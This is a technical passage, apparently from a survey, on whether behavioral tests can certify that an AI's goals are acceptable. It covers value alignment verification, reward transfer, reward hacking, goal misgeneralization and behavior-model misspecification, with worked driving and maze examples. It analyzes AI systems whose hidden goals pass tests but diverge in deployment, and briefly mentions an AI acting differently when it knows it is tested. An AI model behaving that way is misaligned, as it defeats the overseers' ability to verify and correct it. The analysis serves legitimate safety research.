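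These goals make up a small part of C. If every direction of the weight vector is equally likely before the test, their total probability after the test is about 4%. The human's average regret is then about 0.05, and the 0.95-VaR of the regret is 0. This AI would pass under a 95% Bayesian bound, even though the certificate fails.

Bou and colleagues' audit of language models is Bayesian in this sense. Its final check trains a model on the posterior's mean reward. In the example, that mean could be acceptable even if the posterior still included (1, 0.6).

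If the unknown weights had been a person's, a designer could have kept choosing a. When the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, always choosing a has a regret of at most 0.4, and choosing d instead one time in eleven lowers that limit to 0.36.

The tester can close the gap by offering the AI a choice between a and (0, 2). If it picks a, then w₁ ≥ 2w₂, and no remaining goal strictly prefers d. This works because both comparisons trade the features at the same rate. Switching from a to (0, 2) gives up 1 unit of the first feature for 2 of the second, and switching from a to d gives up 2 for 4. The test also reveals the problem with less harm, since the human loses 0.6 if the AI wrongly picks (0, 2), compared with 1.2 if it wrongly picks d.

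Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, gives the general rule. The tests rule out a strict preference for d exactly when a − d is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the differences a − x, where each x is a rejected test option. The original test gave the differences (1, −1) and (0.4, −0.6). No such sum equals a − d = (2, −4), because the second entry of any sum is at most 1.5 times the first in size.

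Two kinds of goal that could still lead to d can pass the extra test. An AI with weights (1, 0.5) values a, (0, 2) and d equally, so it might pick a in the test and d in deployment. The tester can remove such ties by making the alternative slightly better, such as (0, 2.1). The other kind of goal is the zero reward, which no pattern of choices can rule out.

### Value alignment verification

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) give the nearest formal version of the certificate in *Value Alignment Verification*. They want a short "driver's test" that a human can give to any AI. An AI's policy is ε-value aligned if its regret under the human's reward is at most ε from every state, including states it would rarely reach. For exact alignment, ε is zero.

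They assume that the AI is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward R′. If OPT(R) is the set of all optimal policies under R, a rational AI is exactly aligned with a human whose reward is R when

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

In words, every policy that is optimal for the AI must be optimal for the human.

Checking that R′ belongs to the consistent reward set of the human's policy is not enough to show that R′ is an acceptable goal, because the AI might follow a different policy that is also optimal under R′. This can happen on the open road when the human has weights of 0.6 on speed and −0.4 on grass, and so overtakes on the left. All four AI goals below are in the consistent reward set.

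| AI's weights on speed and grass | What the AI might do | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Anything | No |
| (1, 0) | Use the left lane or the verge | No |
| (0, −1) | Use the left lane or follow the truck | No |
| (0.9, −0.1) | Use the left lane | Yes |

Brown and colleagues therefore define the aligned reward set, which contains only the rewards R′ with OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R). To show that an AI's weights w′ belong to it, the tester compares every action a that is optimal for the human in a state s with every action b that isn't:

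w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

Φ(s, a) is the list of feature totals from taking action a in state s and following the human's policy afterwards. Each inequality defines a strict half-space, which excludes its boundary and so rules out ties and the zero reward. On the open road, the two wrong moves from each of the three places give six inequalities, which reduce to w_speed > 0 and w_grass < 0.

The proof assumes that all the inequalities hold. In that case, no one-step departure from the human's policy helps the AI, so the human's policy is optimal under R′. Every action that is wrong for the human is then strictly worse under R′ than a right one, so no optimal policy for the AI takes a wrong action.

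Passing the test proves that an AI is aligned, but some aligned AIs fail it. Suppose the human values three options at 1, 1 and 0, and the AI values them at 1, 0 and 0.5. The AI takes the first option, and no other option is better for the human. It still fails because the inequalities also require it to prefer the second option to the third.

The inequalities depend only on the human's reward and the environment, so the tester can compute them once, use linear programming to remove redundant ones, and give every AI the same test.

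### What the tester can ask

Theorem 1 in *Value Alignment Verification* covers four kinds of query. It assumes that the AI is rational and that its reward is linear in the same k features as the human's. In the table, m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

| What the AI reveals | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen states | At most k |
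| Its values for states and actions | At most k(m + 1) |
| Its preferences between trajectories | Grows with the logarithm of the precision required |

For the car, with two features and moves that never fail, the limits in the first three rows are 1, 2 and 4. The weights can be found by solving a system of linear equations if the rewards are known in enough different states. The rewards can be calculated from the values, because the reward in a state equals the value of an action there minus γ times the average value of the next state. Each preference between two trajectories restricts the weights to an open half-space.

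In the first three kinds of query, the AI reports numbers about its own goals, and the theorem assumes these reports are true. Observing the AI's behavior also requires trust, because finite tests can't single out the goals of an AI that can react to being tested (Santos-Grueiro, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, 2026).

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment when the AI is a black box that need not be rational. For example, an AI that acts wrongly at random one time in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 queries without a mistake. If the AI is assumed to be rational, observing its actions is more informative, because each one must be optimal under its goal. But other actions may be equally good under that goal, and the observations don't rule this out.

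For black-box policies they try three shortcuts that check the AI's actions in selected states, and compare them on random grids using 50 sampled misaligned agents:

- Checking states where the choice of action matters most to the human takes many queries, and the number grows with the size of the grid even when the reward stays equally simple.
- Checking actions along trajectories chosen to teach the human's reward is almost always accurate, but still takes many queries.
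- Checking one state for each inequality that the others don't imply takes few queries, but passes some misaligned agents.

Tests that use the AI's weights or its preferences between trajectories made no mistakes on the same grids.

### From an island to a road

One demonstration uses a small island where the human's reward is 50 for the goal square, −1 for each white square and −50 for water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational AI there. One checks whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more white squares, and the other whether it would rather cross white squares than water. If the AI passes both, it will behave well on this island, but its reward weights may still differ from the human's, so a different map could need different questions.

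The driving test is harder to build because the tester doesn't know the human's reward function and must work from the human's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Brown and colleagues first use a simulated human. They estimate how much better one trajectory in each pair is, drop pairs where the difference is smaller than ε, and remove questions whose answers follow from the others. One test kept only six of the original 100 questions and had perfect accuracy.

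The accuracy test used AI reward functions sampled around the human's true one, with the aim that about half would be aligned. An AI counted as aligned if it agreed with the human on a larger bank of questions of the same kind, which began with at least 1,000. The result therefore shows that six questions can substitute for a much longer questionnaire, but it doesn't show how the AIs would drive.

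In a pilot study with real preferences, the highest accuracy was 72%, on a set of AI rewards of which about half were again meant to be aligned. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and labeled a reward as aligned if the best trajectory under it looked reasonable. They call this labeling method "unjustified" because one good trajectory doesn't show how the AI would behave in states that trajectory doesn't reach.

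Accuracy was highest at an ε of about 1. With smaller values, the test kept noisy questions that aligned AIs failed, and with larger ones it dropped questions that would have caught misaligned AIs. Passing a misaligned AI is the more serious error because it makes the certificate false, whereas failing an aligned one only means that a good AI goes unused.

### Two environments for every deployment

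Each test described so far covers one environment. Theorem 2 in *Value Alignment Verification* gives a test that covers every environment with the same states and the same human reward, even if the actions, transitions and starting points differ. This test needs only two environments, but the tester must be able to design them freely and see the AI's complete policy in each.

The tester first rescales the human's reward so that the best state gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In every other state, the AI can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the human's best state with some probability and to the worst otherwise. After the gamble, it stays where it lands.

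Suppose γ = 0.9, the tolerance ε is 1, and the human gives a state a reward of 0.4. In one test environment, the gamble from this state has a 35% chance of success, and the AI must stay. In the other, it has a 45% chance, and the AI must gamble. An AI that does both has a rescaled reward between 0.35 and 0.45 for that state. For every state, the tester sets the odds ε(1 − γ)/2 = 0.05 below and above the human's reward.

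If the AI passes everywhere, its rewards are all within 0.05 of the human's, so no policy's return differs by more than 0.5 between the two reward functions. The AI's policy scores at least as well as the human's favorite policy when both are judged by the AI's own reward. It can therefore fall short of the human's favorite by at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under the human's reward, in any environment with this discount factor.

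*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an earlier method for finding an unknown reward by observing an agent in several designed environments. The number of environments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states. Verification takes fewer environments because the tester already knows the right answer. For example, finding an unknown number between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 takes about four yes-or-no questions, while checking that it lies within 0.05 of 0.4 takes two.

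Each of the two queries reveals a whole policy, however, so with 1,000 states the tester has to check almost 2,000 choices. The tester must also know the human's reward in every state and be able to send the AI to the best and worst states, which may be impossible or reckless if the worst state is a real catastrophe. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the state, and it doesn't cover options involving states absent from the tests.

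The proof also divides by the gap between the AI's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent between all states. Such an AI could give the right answers in both environments and then do anything.

### Choosing better tests

Testers usually have to work with the environments they have. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) studies when a reward learned in some environments is safe to use in others. The paper calls a learned reward ε-transferable if its optimal policy has a regret of at most ε under the expert's true reward in every new environment. If the human is the expert and the AI's goal is the learned reward, this is the certificate's condition for a single goal.

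One of their examples shows how weak two tests can be. The expert's reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the only two states. In the first test environment, actions have no effect. In the second, a single action slightly raises the chance of staying in state 0. An agent with the opposite reward behaves the same as the expert in the first environment and almost the same in the second. In a third environment, an agent in state 1 can stay or leave, and an agent in state 0 always returns to state 1. With γ = 0.9 and no randomness in the agents' choices, the expert stays in state 1 and earns a discounted total of 9.5, averaged over the two starting states. The opposite agent leaves state 1 whenever it can, which earns only 5 under the expert's reward.

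The slight effect in this example would be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if we knew the behavior perfectly, but with finite data the test environments must differ by a large enough margin. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this difference with angles between the environments' transition laws and prove that two sufficiently different environments can guarantee transfer to any other.

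*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to choose which of the available environments to observe the expert in. The learner first observes the expert in each one in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then picks the environment where good behavior depends most on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. The worst regret across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

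A tester could apply the same rule to an AI, but not every uncertainty about its goals would matter. In the example with option d, when w₁ is 1, the tester only needs to know whether w₂ exceeds 0.5, so it doesn't matter whether w₂ is 0.1 or 0.3.

### Giving the AI fewer options

The tester can also make the certificate valid again by keeping d out of deployment. Then a is still a best option for every AI that picked it in the original test, and only ties and the zero reward remain a concern.

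Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this remedy some formal support. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If an agent can use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs exist.

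In the example, the human and the AI with weights (1, 0.6) rank a, b and c in the same order, but they can disagree once the AI can also randomize. Suppose it can choose a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of b. The human prefers the lottery to c (0.84 to 0.72), but the AI prefers c to the lottery (0.96 to 0.92). The certificate still holds, because both rank a highest. The disagreement matters if the AI fails to find its best policy, for example because it is still in training.

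Even an unhackable pair of rewards can fail the certificate. In the paper's example of a cleaning robot, the human values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom. The two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. Still, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, because its reward is the same either way.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the result for finite lists of policies. Safe pairs exist only if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two rewards that aren't constant rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on one line.

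The paper is mainly about an agent with the right reward but wrong beliefs about its environment. In the example, an AI with exactly the human's weights might expect d to give (1, 4) instead of (−1, 4). It would then value d at 1.8 and take it. The paper finds that the conditions that guarantee safe pairs of rewards on a finite list of options don't guarantee safe pairs of world models. Restricting options to a short list therefore protects less against false beliefs than against bad goals, and a certificate about goals depends on the assumption that the AI knows what its actions do.

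### When human values are uncertain too

If the tester has only a set H of possible human rewards, the certificate has to cover every combination:

for every g in C, every h in H, and every policy π that is optimal for g in deployment, regret(h, π) ≤ threshold

This limits how low the threshold can be, even if the tester knows the AI's goal exactly. Suppose the human's weights could be (1, 0.2) or (1, 0.6). Option a then has a regret of up to 0.4, and option d has a regret of up to 1.2. The best policy chooses d one time in four and limits regret to 0.3, which is the uninformativeness of what the tester knows about the human. But an AI that maximizes its own weighted sum would randomize only if a and d were tied, and then it could equally take d every time. The lowest threshold the tester can certify is therefore 0.4, for an AI that reliably picks a.

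Brown and colleagues' driving test describes the human's reward only through the human's preferences. If an AI gives the same answers as the human, its weights lie in the same region as the human's, but the two sets of weights could still differ. In the example, a human with weights (1, 0.2) and an AI with weights (1, 0.6) both prefer a to b and a to c. They agree on every question in the test but disagree about d.

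When C and H are the same region, any reward in it could be the human's or the AI's. A certificate with a threshold of zero then requires any two of these rewards to have the same optimal policies, which is again Skalse and colleagues' stricter condition. The tester can no longer accept an AI goal that differs harmlessly from the human's, because the answers don't show which differences are harmless.

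## Goals that agree in tests and diverge in deployment

Tests cannot certify that an AI's goals are acceptable if even one harmful goal is consistent with everything the AI did in them. Such a goal always exists when deployment includes a harmful state that the AI could not reach in any test.

### States that no test can reach

Suppose that no policy can reach state x in any test. Take any goal g in the consistent set C, and form a new goal g⁺ by adding a bonus B for every step spent in x. In a test,

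return of π under g⁺ = return of π under g + B × (discounted time that π spends in x)

and the time spent in x is zero for every policy. Each policy therefore has the same return under both goals. The same policies are optimal, the others fall short by the same amounts, and a soft-optimal agent picks each action with the same probability. So g⁺ is in C too, whichever of these behavior models the tester assumes. In deployment some policy can reach x, and a large enough B makes going there the best option.

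For the car, x could be a building site behind a gate that stays locked in every test. An AI with weights of 0.6 on speed and −0.4 on grass gets 5.4 by overtaking. If its goal also gives 0.7 for each step on the site and the gate is open in deployment, the AI drives in, because entering gets it 9 × 0.7 = 6.3. An AI whose goal gives nothing for being on the site would have produced the same test results.

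Longer tests of the same kind don't help. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards of unreachable transitions remain undetermined even after unlimited demonstrations from a soft-optimal agent or unlimited comparisons between complete runs. Comparisons between fragments of runs can constrain these rewards, because a fragment can begin in a state that no run reaches. A tester could ask the AI whether it would rather spend ten steps on the site or in the left lane, but would have to trust the answer. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the reachable states in the two environments are very different, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

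The learner that avoided unfamiliar terrain faced the same ambiguity, but its designer made it plan for the lowest allowed weight. It was cautious because it was uncertain about someone else's reward, and an AI that acts on its own goal has no such reason to be careful. If that AI's weight on the terrain is +1, it will seek the terrain out. The guarantee for rewards correlated with a proxy doesn't cover this case either, because it applies only to policies that stay where the reference policy goes.

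### Options the AI declined

Now suppose the gate was open in one test and the AI drove past. Entering would have reduced its return from everything else it wants by 3 units. Let b be the value to the AI of what it would have found inside. Driving past was optimal only if b − 3 ≤ 0, so b is at most 3.

In deployment the site is closer and the AI gives up only 1 unit by entering, so it enters whenever the bonus b is more than 1. Any b above 1 and up to 3, such as 2, fits the test but makes the AI enter in deployment. The harm to people can be much larger than these numbers, which measure only what the AI gives up and gains.

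The limit of 3 applies to the bonus after discounting and after allowing for chance. If entering gives the AI a probability p of collecting a one-time bonus B after t steps, the test shows only that

p × γᵗ × B ≤ 3

With γ = 0.9, a bonus B that the AI is sure to collect on the next step can be at most 3.3. A bonus ten steps away with a 10% chance of being collected can be as high as 86. As that chance falls toward zero, the limit on B grows without bound, so an unreachable state can carry a bonus of any size.

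This calculation also assumes that the rest of the AI's goal is fixed. Skalse and colleagues find that rewards in reachable but unvisited states can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily", because the rewards for moving into those states can compensate. For example, an AI might value the site at 100 and dislike the only entrance in the test by 98. The net value is 2, so it drives past when entering carries a penalty of 3. If the site has a second entrance in deployment, the AI can get the full 100. One declined route therefore limits the combined value of the route and the destination, but it limits the value of the destination alone only if the tester can rule out preferences about how the AI gets there.

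Goals that agree in tests can diverge even in familiar places if actions have different effects in deployment. Suppose an action in the test leads to one of two places with equal probability. A goal could add 100 when the action leads to the first place and subtract 100 when it leads to the second. The average is zero, so this doesn't change the AI's behavior in the test. If the odds in deployment are 60 to 40 in favor of the first place, the same action is worth an extra 20 on average.

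Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If an action's transition probabilities differ between the two environments, then for any average reward, there is a goal that is indistinguishable in the tests and gives the action that reward in deployment. Skalse and Abate conclude from the same result that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to a new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads and that can be arbitrarily large. If the additions in the example were limited to 1, the action would be worth at most 0.2 more.

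### Choosing informative tests

When the AI declines an option, the test is most informative if the penalty for taking it was small. If the AI drives past the site when the penalty for entering is only 0.5, then b is at most 0.5, and the AI will also drive past when the penalty is 1. To rule out a harmful detour, the tester should offer it with a penalty no higher than the lowest one the AI will meet in deployment.

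The tester can also make the AI's preferred option harder to reach. In a maze example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y when it lies on a shortest path. The agent's behavior in a second maze with different walls shows that it does value y. In a third, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent stays where it ends up, the value of y must be at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the value of x.

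A tester with full control of the environment can make the agent choose between two states. From either state, the agent can stay or move to the other, so its choice shows which it prefers. One environment can hold many such pairs, and each round halves the number of states that could be the agent's favorite. With 1,000 states, ten rounds are enough to find it.

Usually the tester can choose only from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh propose greedily picking the environment whose least informative outcome would remove the largest volume from the consistent set. This rule suits a tester who wants to learn the whole reward, but not one who wants a certificate, because a test that removes 99% of the goals may leave all the harmful ones. If no environment on the list lets the agent reach the building site, testing in any order won't narrow the site's possible rewards.

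### Limits on what an AI could want

The bonus argument works because a goal can assign any reward to the site, whatever it assigns elsewhere. Restricting the possible goals can therefore restore a guarantee.

The strongest restriction is a short list of features that people and the AI share. Suppose deployment includes a gravel track that never appeared in a test, and we know the AI's reward represents gravel with features of 1 for speed and 0.5 for grass. Overtaking on the open road already showed that the AI's weight on grass is zero or less, so no consistent goal strictly prefers gravel to the left lane.

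Limits on the size of rewards help less. If the bonus for the site can't exceed 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the site can add at most 9 to the AI's return. The limit protects people only if going there lowers the AI's return from other rewards by more than 9.

The tester might instead assume that the AI has the simplest goal that fits its behavior. This rules out a goal with an extra clause about building sites, because the clause makes the goal longer to describe. But a harmful or useless goal can be just as simple as the intended one. If a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top left corner, "go to the corner" is no more complicated than "go to the cheese". The length of a description also depends on which concepts have short names, and nobody knows which concepts have short names inside a trained network.

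In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown and colleagues call shared linear features their biggest assumption. They point out that the features can be complex ones that a neural network has learned, and that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants and ask about the missing ones. That helps when a robot is still learning from a person, but it doesn't show a tester which features an already trained AI uses.

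There is some evidence that trained networks have simpler preferences than their size suggests. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a colored shape in a maze, then trained many of them again on a second object. They tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes that never appeared in training. Training had not determined what an agent should do with these pairs, but for 108 of the agents, giving each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs.

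A model with ten hidden variables, one for each color and shape, predicted the preferences of 298 agents from their training history better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, even though each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. If so few variables could also predict the preferences of larger systems, a tester might be able to justify a short list of features.

The other findings make that harder. Shape usually mattered more than color, and training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of another, so the agents' features didn't match the researchers' labels exactly. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so a tester who knew only the final training goal would have missed them. Brown and Young built the objects from known colors and shapes, but nobody has a comparable list of features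 for a large AI system. A model that is wrong about one held-out pair in ten also can't support a claim about every pair.

Another approach is to train a policy that people can read. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), an agent with a decision-tree policy has to reach a goal and avoid lava, which both stay in place throughout training. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Nobody can yet read a network with millions of parameters this way.

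### Goal misgeneralization and minimax regret

The mouse that learns to go to the corner is a standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study how the choice of training objective affects this risk.

They describe an environment as a set of levels, such as mazes with different layouts, and assume that the policy can see which level it is in. There is a true goal, which supplies the reward in training, and a proxy goal, which the designer need not know about. They sort levels into two kinds:

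- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Cheese in the corner is an example.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal.

The non-distinguishing condition is Brown and colleagues' condition for an aligned reward, applied to a single level. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

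Standard training maximizes average return over the training levels. In practice it stops somewhere within ε of the maximum. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, and the first theorem shows that if α ≤ ε, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as a success:

- On the non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, and on the others it loses at most 1, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε.
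- In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, a policy could lose at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy is possible but doesn't show that training will produce it.

The alternative is to minimize regret on the levels where it is largest. An imaginary adversary picks the levels, and if the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. Since the policy sees the level, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels in deployment. The proof does not depend on the proxy. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every possible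 mixture must be within ε of minimax regret.

The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see everything about the level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse has time to open only one. Choosing at random gives the lowest worst-case regret, 0.5. If the cheese is always behind the left door in deployment, the mouse still loses 0.5 on average, although always going left would lose nothing.

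### Mice, cheese and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these predictions on 13 × 13 grids. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested shares of zero and 100% for comparison. The last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before standard training on randomly drawn levels produced the intended behavior.

| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
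|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on the ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on the distinguishing ones, so they had the wrong goal rather than too little skill. Longer training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, standard training eventually succeeded with a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

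The regret-based methods store 4,096 levels on which the agent seems to have high regret, and train the agent on them. The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, can only store levels that it draws. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, so it can fill the store with variations of a rare level. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the true goal at a share of 1%. ACCEL did so in all three environments at every positive share tested, provided it could calculate the best possible return on each level exactly.

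Without that calculation, the methods estimate the best possible return on a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. This failed badly in Keys and Chests, where ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its estimated regret is small even when its true regret is large. ACCEL therefore neglected the distinguishing levels it needed and did worse than standard training.

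The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but couldn't move the cheese out of the corner. A version that could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even when the original training levels had no distinguishing levels among them. In 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was, some agents found it in most places but missed it in others.

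Replacing regret with low return made the results much worse. An adversary that minimizes return tends to select mazes where walls cut off the cheese, because every policy scores zero there. With most training mixtures, about 80% of its stored levels were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a regret-based adversary gains nothing by selecting it.

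The goal a network learns can also depend on details of its input that have nothing to do with the reward. In the main experiments, the agent's input encoded the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. With one channel each, even standard training was fairly robust at low shares. Adding channels for the dish made standard training much more likely to produce the wrong goal but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

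### A worst case over environments

The minimax-regret guarantee has the same form as the others, but the worst case is over levels instead of rewards:

for every level θ in the set, regret(h, π, θ) ≤ ε

Here h is the human's reward, which the trainer knows. The guarantee limits the policy's behavior on those levels but doesn't identify its goal. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants yellow things both have zero regret. They behave differently in a maze with a banana, which is outside the set. The unreachable-state argument applies here too, with a missing level in place of a missing state.

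Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the trainer can run the agent on distinguishing levels and that the reward is reliable there, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A finished training run also doesn't prove that the worst regret is below ε, because the adversary examines only a tiny fraction of the more than 10⁵⁰ possible wall layouts on a 13 × 13 grid.

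Someone still has to decide how much regret is acceptable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparing an AI with the best possible policy can't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the return if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is the return from a simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a world whose state is random at every step. They measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls from the baseline toward the orthogonal value.

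Suppose the best policy returns 100, the baseline is 60 and the orthogonal value is −940. An AI with a regret of 30 returns 70, which is better than having no AI. An AI with a regret of 50 does harm, but its return is only 1% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value, like a robot that knocks over a vase. With a regret of 900, the return is 86% of the way there. In this example, a certificate would need a threshold of 40 or less to guarantee that deploying the AI is no worse than leaving it switched off.

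## When the AI's behavior does not reveal its goals

All the arguments so far about an AI's goals have relied on a model of its behavior, usually that it takes whatever action is best for its goal, both in tests and in deployment. An AI that plans badly doesn't fit this model, and neither does one that acts differently when it believes it is being tested. The tester may then compute the wrong set of goals, and a valid proof about that set may not apply to the AI's actual goal.

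### A valid proof about the wrong goals

In the earlier building-site example, the AI car being tested can either overtake for an immediate reward of 1, or wait one step for the gate to open and then collect a bonus b on the site behind it. The AI overtakes. A tester who assumes that it plans ahead with γ = 0.9 infers that 0.9 × b ≤ 1, so b is at most about 1.11.

In deployment the gate is already open, so the AI can collect b at once, and a longer line of trucks makes overtaking worth 2. Since b is at most 1.11 under every goal in the tester's set, overtaking is always worth more. This proves that no consistent goal leads the AI onto the site.

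Now suppose that the AI ignores all later rewards and that b is 5. In the test it overtakes, because waiting earns no immediate reward. In deployment it compares 5 with 2 and drives onto the site.

| Assumed behavior model | Values of b that fit the test | Does the proof work? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead with γ = 0.9 | 1.11 or less | Yes |
| Looks only at the immediate reward | Any value | No |

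The proof is valid, but the true goal is missing from the set because the tester misjudged how far ahead the AI looks. Repeating the test would never restore it. A test with the gate already open would have revealed this mistake, because the AI would have entered. Entering requires b to be at least 2, which contradicts the earlier limit of 1.11.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the behavior model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The formula for a soft-optimal expert helps show why. If one expert takes an action once in 1,000 times and another takes it once in a million times, the inferred penalty for that action is about 6.9λ for the first and 13.8λ for the second. The penalty doubles even though the experts differ in fewer than one action in 1,000. A wrong value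 of the noise parameter c had a similar effect on the Bayesian bounds.

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), aims to determine exactly which errors each behavior model can tolerate. It also describes how to reduce the errors, either by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model from data.

A cautious tester could allow for several ways of planning at once. Call a rule that turns a goal into a policy a planner. The certificate then has to cover pairs:

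for every planner p on the list and every goal g such that p(g) fits the tests, regret(h, p(g)) ≤ threshold

Here p(g) is the policy that planner p produces for goal g, and h is the human's reward. When the list includes the short-sighted planner, the certificate for the car fails, as it should. We still need to determine how long the list has to be.

### Goals and planning errors

If every planner is possible, an agent's behavior is consistent with every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

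Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that learn what people want, and for such a machine the result is bad news. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. They take this bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, and a short calculation explains it. If the reward could be R or its exact opposite, −R, then

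regret(R, π) + regret(−R, π) = (highest return under R) − (lowest return under R)

The right-hand side is the largest regret any policy can have under R, so at least one of the two regrets on the left-hand side is half of it or more. The coin toss on the road with the left lane closed has a regret of 4.5 out of a possible 9, which is exactly at this limit.

A planner that ignores its goal sounds absurd, and the natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. Unfortunately, every policy has some very short explanations that are useless:

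- The reward is always zero, and the planner always outputs the policy.
- The reward is 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for all others, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for all others, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these programs is barely longer than one that just produces the policy. No explanation can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. The useless explanations are therefore among the simplest.

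A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large each one was, and the behavior doesn't contain this information. Armstrong and Mindermann state this part as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational.

Even if a tester could rule out the useless explanations, another problem would remain. Any sensible explanation can be changed by reversing the goal and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives. These reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and the program is only a few characters longer. The tester therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an AI that serves people well from one that wants to harm them and plans exactly backwards.

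These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. But they hold for any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward. The simplicity argument still fails if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. Someone certifying an AI who knew that much could score the policy directly under the human's reward and wouldn't need to know the AI's goal. The reversed explanation is also harmless as long as the AI stays the same, because it predicts the same actions as the correct one in every situation. It becomes dangerous if further training corrects the AI's "planning errors", or if someone gives the inferred goal to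 another system.

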